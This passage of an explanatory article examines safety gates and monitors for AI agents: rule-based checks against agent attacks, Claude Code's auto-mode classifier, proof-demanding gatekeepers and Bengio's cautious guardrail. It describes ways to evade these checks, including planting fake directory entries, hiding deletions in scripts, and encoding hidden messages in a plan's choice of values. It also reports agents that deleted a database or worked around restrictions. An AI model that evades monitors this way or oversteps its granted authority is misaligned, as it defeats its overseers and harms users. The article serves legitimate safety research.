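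The recordings came from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which each call looks ordinary and the harm comes from the sequence. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%. With so few harmless runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%.

On the banking tasks, the five rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. They over-block because the recordings contain almost no approvals. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so the agent has no chance to ask for approval. A rule against transfers without approval therefore in effect forbids all transfers, which are a banking assistant's main job.

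This is partly a fault of the benchmark. In 52.5% of the recordings in τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. General rules might raise fewer false alarms on τ-bench, but it contains no attacks, so nobody can use it to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

More specific rules can use other information in the record. In two banking runs, for example, an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transactions, and in the other it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. The final calls look alike, but a rule that checks them against earlier results can distinguish them.

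| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Flag transfers to payees not in the account records | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Flag everything the agent sends out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Flag emails to people not in the directory | 39.2% | 10.9% |

(The first two rows cover banking tasks and the last two cover office tasks.)

Rules that rely on the record give attackers a reason to tamper with it. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker, 94% of the flagged transfers and 99% of the flagged emails passed as familiar. They closed this gap by trusting a name only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. An attacker who controlled the directory could still get past this check.

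### What a block costs

A false alarm doesn't always mean a failed task, since the agent may find another way. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured failed tasks directly, in cases where the data change between the agent's decision and its action. For example, an agent may read that a saved copy of some data passed validation and decide to put that copy into use. The action is still safe if somebody then updates an audit note on the record, but not if the copy fails a new validation.

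The experiment ran sixteen kinds of action on a real database while another program made changes at the worst possible moment. It tested each guard on 3,520 decisions.

| The guard blocks the action if | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 0 | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record has changed | 0 | 80% | 38.1% |
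| a listed safety condition no longer holds | 0 | 0% | 74.4% |

The three guards would score the same on a test that counted only unsafe writes. Part of the shortfall in the last column is unavoidable, because in 45.5% of the decisions the change had made the action unsafe. The most permissive guard also depends on its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that weren't on the list, and the guard blocked none of them.

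The timing of the check also matters. When a program checked the conditions first and wrote to the database in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check at all. The experiment forced a change between the two steps every time, so the rate would normally be far lower. But a gate that approves a deletion based on minute-old facts has the same weakness.

Blocking can also keep a system in a dangerous state. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, put an agent in charge of a simulated power grid that already had overloaded lines and needed several actions to recover. A gate tested each proposed action on a copy of the simulation. When the gate allowed only actions that led to a fully safe grid, the agent recovered the grid in none of 21 episodes, because no first action could make it fully safe. When the gate also allowed partial progress, the agent recovered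 the grid in all 21.

Partial progress needs a careful definition. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, an action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total but may burn out the first line. Zhou and colleagues' gate therefore requires that no new line becomes overloaded and that no overloaded line gets more than slightly worse. Gates that used only the total overload recovered at most 9 of the 21 episodes. On a larger set of scenarios, however, one of these gates recovered 96 of 120, while the stricter gate recovered all 120. These results all assume that the simulation matches the grid exactly.

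### A gate in a widely used coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving. Other users turned off the checks completely.

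Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of these questions to the user with a separate classifier model that reviews each tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says it also blocks actions that go beyond the task or seem to result from hostile text. After a block, Claude tries another approach. The Decoder reports that after three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

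The classifier checks what a command will do as well as how it is written. According to gu-log (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents. Otherwise an agent could get a forbidden deletion past the check by putting it in a file with a harmless name.

In Anthropic's tests, according to the same summary, the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If errors are independent, a harmless task of 100 calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block. That is tolerable when the agent can usually find another way. The miss rate is more worrying and also less certain, since a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A programmer with an irreplaceable database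 would still want to back it up and run the agent from an account that can't delete it.

### Enforcing limits and training the agent

Developers could instead train the model to refuse dangerous requests, as they do for chatbots. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that this misjudges where the harm lies. If a chatbot writes instructions for a weapon, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn to recognise it, but the call "delete user 7731" isn't harmful in itself. It is fine if the user wanted that account deleted, and harmful if the user didn't or if an attacker's email asked for it.

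Let auth(a) be the authority that an action a exercises, and A the authority that the user granted. Li and Zhao count an action as aligned if it meets three conditions:

- It accomplishes what the user wants.
- It stays within the granted authority, so auth(a) ⊆ A.
- It doesn't follow instructions from an attacker.

The usual safety score measures only whether a model refused harmful requests and complied with harmless ones. An agent that uses access to the whole account to tidy one folder therefore gets a perfect score, even though it violates the second condition.

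Li and Zhao cite experiments in which training models to resist attacks made them perform worse. A model without this training refused to delete an account when a retrieved document asked for the deletion as a "demonstration". A trained version complied with such requests 78% of the time, apparently because the requests lacked the wording it had learned to distrust. Trained models also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make actions safe, and that a program outside the model has to check each action against the authority granted.

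The argument for an outside check is persuasive. Lemkin's agent deleted the database despite his instruction. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions during tests and internal use, it mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Training can also help. A developer can include the user's permissions in the model's input and train the model to respect them, or to ask when they are unclear. The failures that Li and Zhao describe come from particular training methods, and other models do much better. In Shi and colleagues' tests without any gate, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o but only 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist hostile instructions. The models differ in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole gap. With Progent as the gate, the rates fell to 1.0% for GPT-4o,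 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign.

Training also matters for outputs that the gate doesn't check. Progent and MENTOR check tool calls, so neither can stop an agent from giving its user false information in an ordinary reply. If a user asks which database is safe to delete and the agent answers wrongly, the user may delete the live one by hand.

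## Proving safety against a model of the world

Most gates on tool calls allow or block an action based on its type, such as deleting a live database, rather than its consequences. This doesn't work well for an agent that runs a power grid or a dam, because almost any of its actions could be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. A gate for such an agent has to predict consequences, so it needs a model of the part of the world that the agent affects. Some researchers want powerful AI systems to act only on plans that come with a proof of safety based on such a model.

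### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts. (Dalrymple is the researcher who writes as davidad.)

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or at least a numerical bound, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

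They argue that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir that holds 90 million cubic metres of water. The specification says that it must never hold more than 100 million. According to the world model, between 2 and 6 million flow in each day, and the model gives no probabilities within that range because nobody can estimate them reliably. A gatekeeper, which is a gate that demands a proof, would handle a three-day plan like this:

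1. The AI system submits a plan to release 4 million a day, together with a proof. The volume can rise by at most 6 − 4 = 2 million a day, so it can't exceed 96 million.
2. The gatekeeper checks that each step of the proof follows from the world model and that the conclusion meets the specification.
3. If the proof is correct, the plan goes ahead. A plan to release only 2 million a day has no correct proof, because the volume could reach 102 million, so the gatekeeper rejects it.
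4. While the plan is running, a monitor compares the measured inflow with the model. If 9 million flow in on the first day, the model was wrong, and a simple backup controller takes over.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, points out in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the AI system itself can remain a black box, because the gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which takes little computation. A program that computes a shield has to find the safe actions itself, which limits the size of its model, whereas a gatekeeper leaves that search to the untrusted AI system.

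An untrusted system might still use its choice of plan to send a hidden message. Releases of 4 million and 4.1 million a day are both safe, so the system could encode a message in the decimals. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. For example, people could ask for the smallest constant release that is certain to be safe, which is about 2.67 million a day. The system could then only give that answer or decline to answer, so it could convey at most one bit.

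As with a shield, the guarantee is only as good as the model. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any given day, Dalrymple and colleagues would put the probability that a proven plan stays safe for n days at 0.999ⁿ or higher. That lower bound is 99.7% for three days but 69% for a year. One remedy is to approve plans for short periods and shut the system down if it can't produce a new proof in time.

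Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. One system can combine several kinds, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of its customers. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing what a person might do without giving probabilities, as the reservoir model does for the inflow.

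The specification has to be something a system can satisfy completely. Once the reservoir is certain to stay below 100 million, the AI system gains nothing by making it safer, so it has no reason to drain it.

### The open agency architecture

An earlier version of this plan was the open agency architecture, which davidad outlined in December 2022. The name comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which proposes that people use advanced AI through "open agencies" that combine human guidance with AI planning, instead of through a single opaque agent.

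davidad's design keeps three jobs apart: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. As Kolly and Segerie explain it, language models would write the world model and people would check it line by line. The level of detail would vary. A robot in a room usually doesn't need any chemistry, but if it is doing a chemistry experiment, the model has to include reactions that could cause an explosion. Another AI system would learn a plan inside the model, and software would try to prove limits on how badly the plan could turn out. The agents that carried out the plan would have deadlines, perhaps a week for the main planner and a minute for an agent with a small task. After the deadline, an agent's reward would turn negative unless it shut down.

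The deontic sufficiency hypothesis concerns the specification in this plan. A second hypothesis, scientific sufficiency, is that people can build a world model accurate enough to rely on and still understand it as well as they understand existing science. davidad thought building it would be one of humanity's most significant scientific projects, though cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie worried that the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year during the work.

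davidad expected that if one of the hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is plausible if the problem is that nobody can find a proof, but a fact missing from the world model, like the weak bridge, could easily go unnoticed.

### Keeping several theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers what to do when nobody knows which world model is right. Suppose there are several candidate theories, one of which is correct. If a guardrail averages their estimates of a risk, the incorrect theories may pull the average below the correct estimate. If it uses the highest estimate instead, it never underestimates the risk, but a single absurd theory could make it block everything. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that remain plausible given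 the data.

Suppose a railway wants to send a heavy train over an old bridge and will accept at most a 1% risk of collapse. Three theories about the bridge are equally probable at first. A sensor sounds an alarm if the bridge bends too far under an ordinary train. After each crossing, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's probability by how probable the observation was under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the probabilities after 20 ordinary trains have crossed without an alarm.

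| Theory | Chance of an alarm per ordinary train | Probability after 20 quiet crossings | Chance that the heavy train brings the bridge down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0% | 88.3% | 0.01% |
| Worn | 10% | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Cracked | 20% | 1.0% | 30% |

The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.37%, so a guardrail that used the average would let the heavy train cross. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. It then blocks the action if the risk under any remaining theory exceeds the limit.

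With α = 0.005, the guardrail initially keeps the cracked-bridge theory and blocks the heavy train. After 24 uneventful crossings, the probability of that theory falls to 0.44%, so the guardrail drops it. The highest risk under the remaining theories is 0.5%, so the guardrail lets the train cross.

Bengio and colleagues prove that

the true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

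This holds at every step, for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory. The proof has two steps:

1. Misleading data can make the true theory look improbable, but this rarely goes far. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ.
2. As long as that doesn't happen, its probability is above α. The combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, so the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the highest risk it considers can't be lower than the true one.

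For the bridge, the initial probability is 1/3 and α is 0.005, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 98.5%. The guarantee therefore allows for some mistakes. If the bridge is cracked, there is a 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%, chance of 24 quiet crossings in a row, after which the guardrail would wrongly let the heavy train cross.

A second version of the guardrail doesn't need α. It multiplies each theory's probability by the risk under that theory, and uses the risk from the theory with the largest product. Here it would block the heavy train until the 35th quiet crossing. This version is proven safe only when the observations are independent samples from the same source, and only after some number of observations that the proof doesn't specify.

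Both versions assume that the true theory is one of the candidates. Suppose the river has washed away the ground under the bridge's piers, which doesn't affect the sensor but gives the heavy train a 40% chance of bringing the bridge down. If this theory isn't among the candidates, the first guardrail still lets the train cross after 24 quiet crossings. If it is, quiet crossings fit it as well as they fit the theory that the bridge is sound, so the guardrail blocks heavy trains until someone inspects the piers. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of excessive caution among their open problems.

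They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Until it first succeeds, the theories "harm happened" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data, so the guardrail will probably keep both if α is small enough. If the true theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The payouts depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories of how the machine pays. The machine explodes if it pays out more than a certain amount, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 plays for each guardrail.

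With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every play, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few plays, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is disappointing, because the theorem requires a very small α when there are many theories. With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005.

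Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on explosion risk was 10% per play. If every play carried that risk, the machine would explode in 93% of episodes.

### A predictor without goals

Updating every possible theory about the world is much harder than updating three theories about a bridge. Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the probabilities, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop this idea under the name Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it to filter every action of a more dangerous agent, but leaves open whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

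The network might also develop goals of its own and underestimate a risk on purpose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures meant to prevent this. First, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody acts on it. Second, the training data distinguish claims from facts. A web page stating that a bridge is safe is recorded as something somebody wrote, and the network has to explain why they wrote it. The network is meant to learn what people say and want without copying their aims.

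The finished system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with staying silent. If that amount is 0.69, an answer may at most double the odds, for example by raising a 1% risk to about 2%.

Their theorem shows that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare and training doesn't favour them by accident. They argue that these predictors are rare because a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster deliberately. The theorem doesn't cover unintended errors caused by too little data, as with the washed-out piers, or people who misuse a working predictor.

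The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports C$300 million in funding for Scientist AI from the Canadian and German governments. But the 2026 paper gives requirements but no algorithm for the component that separates claims from facts. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate the core components at scale. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

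### The dispute over world models

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI accept that people can prove things about a model, but doubt that anyone can show that the model matches the world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds tells supporters of the approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", and would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in a critique that Ammann quotes at length, gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land safely or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

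The clearest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order, which somebody could use to produce a deadly virus. Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines come with formal guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds understood this to mean proving that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, and replied that it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson argues that if even that proof is out of reach, people shouldn't expect guarantees against an AI system that escapes human control.

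Omohundro answers that they never proposed such a proof. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would check that each order is on the list. Software can do this, although someone also has to make the machine hard to tamper with. But the board then has to work out which sequences are safe, and a researcher who needs a new one must wait for its approval.

Ammann defends a more ambitious version. A world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it implies is true. The reservoir model is good enough if the real inflow always lies between 2 and 6 million. Similarly, to show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each protein it codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells and find no pair that could let the virus in. Nobody would have to predict how ill it would make someone. Ammann admits that the test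 would also reject some useful gene therapies and that the full scheme is too hard at present. The test covers only infection, so it would miss a sequence that codes for a toxin.

This reply works only if the model is both true and narrow enough to be useful. If engineers could say only that the inflow is between 0 and 60 million a day, the model would be safe to believe, but the gatekeeper could approve only constant releases of at least 56.7 million a day. Those releases would empty the reservoir within two days if no water came in. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

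Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies. They first argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. This is true, and stating them gives critics something specific to check. They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system might predict the world very well without being able, or willing, to write down what it knows in a form people can check.

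The two sides are closer on where proofs could help. Ammann recommends them for electrical grids, supply chains and software, but considers them unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters talk about narrow, well-understood systems when asked if the approach is feasible, but about powerful general AI when asked why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds calls the approach "vaporware" but would welcome a working demonstration. Another commenter thought that label unfair to a proposal less than a year old, when several projects that could test it already had funding.

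### ARIA changes course

The largest of these projects was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, it originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

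In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad, then the programme's director, explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models were likely to soon have many of the skills a specialised team would have developed. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants. ARIA put the money into tools instead, including languages for describing systems, software for storing and checking proofs, and ways for people to review what AI systems write.

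The 2026 thesis, written after Ammann had become programme director, adds the political reason that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, because AI is making attacks easier and formal proofs have already worked there. In an earlier US military programme, formally verified software on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Writing the proofs took so much labour that few other projects did the same, but Ammann expects AI to change that. davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

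Neither of ARIA's two reasons for changing course was that a gatekeeper had failed a test, so the change doesn't refute the original idea, but it does postpone the demonstration that critics asked for. Software is the easiest case because a program is already a formal object, so a model can match it much more closely than it could match a virus or an economy. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it replaces work on AI safety. For example, a verified firewall that keeps attackers out of a power station can't determine whether a plan from the station's own AI system will cause a blackout.

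The thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. As AI systems write more of the proofs, people will have to focus on checking the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants AI systems to help with that too, but acknowledges that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.
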